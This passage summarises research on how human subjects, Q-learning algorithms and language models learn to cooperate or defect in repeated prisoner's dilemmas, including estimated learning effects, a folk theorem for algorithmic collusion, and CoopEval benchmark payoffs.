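The thresholds don't explain how subjects come to cooperate or defect. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model, experience affects only how likely a subject is to cooperate in the first round of a new partnership. That probability starts near one half and is slightly higher the further δ is above δ*. After each partnership, the subject becomes more likely to repeat their first-round action if the total payoff was positive, and less likely if it was negative. Payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 per round and mutual defection gives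 0.

Their estimates give a subject in the running game at δ = 0.75 a 48% chance of cooperating in the first round of the first partnership. Four rounds of mutual cooperation raise this to 66% for the next partner. If the partner alone defects in the first round and both defect afterwards, it falls only to 46%. If the subject is the one who defects first, it falls to 39%. A long, successful partnership therefore encourages cooperation much more than a single betrayal discourages it, which helps explain why a high δ matters more as subjects gain experience.

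Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the model by predicting average cooperation in sessions they had not used to estimate it. Its squared errors were 73% smaller than if they had predicted the same cooperation rate for every session. A formula that used only the distance between δ and δ* reduced the errors by 63%. The model's advantage over the formula was proportionally larger when they predicted cooperation in games that differed from those used for the estimates. There, the model reduced the errors by 80% and the formula reduced them by 71%.

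In the data, first-round cooperation tends to fall over a session if δ is below δ*, and to rise if δ is more than 0.15 above it. In between, it stays at about 50%. In the running game, cooperation would therefore fall if δ is below 0.6 and rise if δ is above 0.75. In simulations, groups with intermediate values of δ still differed greatly after 10,000 partnerships, and 90% of them had cooperation rates between 0% and 79%. All the simulated subjects learned in the same way, so the differences came from chance, including who met whom. An experiment with only a few sessions in this range can therefore mislead.

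### Algorithms that learn together

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compare people with algorithms in the game from the New York experiment. They added laboratory sessions with 240 people at δ = 0.9 and 0.95, with 40 or 48 points for mutual cooperation. The required belief is below 10% in all four treatments, and people cooperated up to 90% of the time.

Pairs of Q-learning algorithms, the kind that learned when to leave a partner, trained together for up to a billion rounds. With standard settings, they cooperated less than people in all twelve combinations of payoffs and δ, and significantly less in eight. At δ = 0.75 with 40 points for mutual cooperation, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms less than 1%. Algorithms that experimented much more during training cooperated slightly more than people when δ was 0.95 and mutual cooperation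 was worth at least 40 points. Some pairs learned to cooperate only after both had defected, so they alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the running game, alternating this way would give each player an average payoff of about 2.

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a folk theorem for such algorithms. It covers any feasible payoffs that exceed what each player could secure against punishers who do not randomise. If δ is high enough, some equilibrium gives almost exactly these payoffs and requires players to remember only a limited number of past rounds. Q-learners will very probably keep following this equilibrium forever if their initial estimates are close enough to those that support it and they adjust them in small enough steps. The same holds for permanent defection, so the theorem does not favour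 cooperation. It shows which outcomes learners can maintain once they are near them, but the paper leaves open how large each equilibrium's basin of attraction is, and therefore how likely learners are to reach it from elsewhere.

Language models can start with some understanding of the game instead of learning it from scratch. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. It compared repeated play at δ = 0.8 with three other ways to support cooperation: showing models the record of a new partner in each round, letting a mediator act for them, and letting them agree on payments that depended on their actions. In theory, all of these can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, although permanent defection remains an equilibrium too. The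 table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round | 7% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| New partners with a record of their own past play | 32% |
| New partners with a record that also covers their past partners | 23% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Agreed payments | 80% |

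These averages include every combination of models, so a cooperative model often met one that defected. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population that began with equal shares of all six models, where the more successful models spread. The average payoff then rose to 99% under repeated play but fell to 2% in single rounds.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated about equally often at δ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With the payoffs in that test, the required belief falls from 43% to 11% over this range, which would probably have a large effect on how often experienced human players cooperate.
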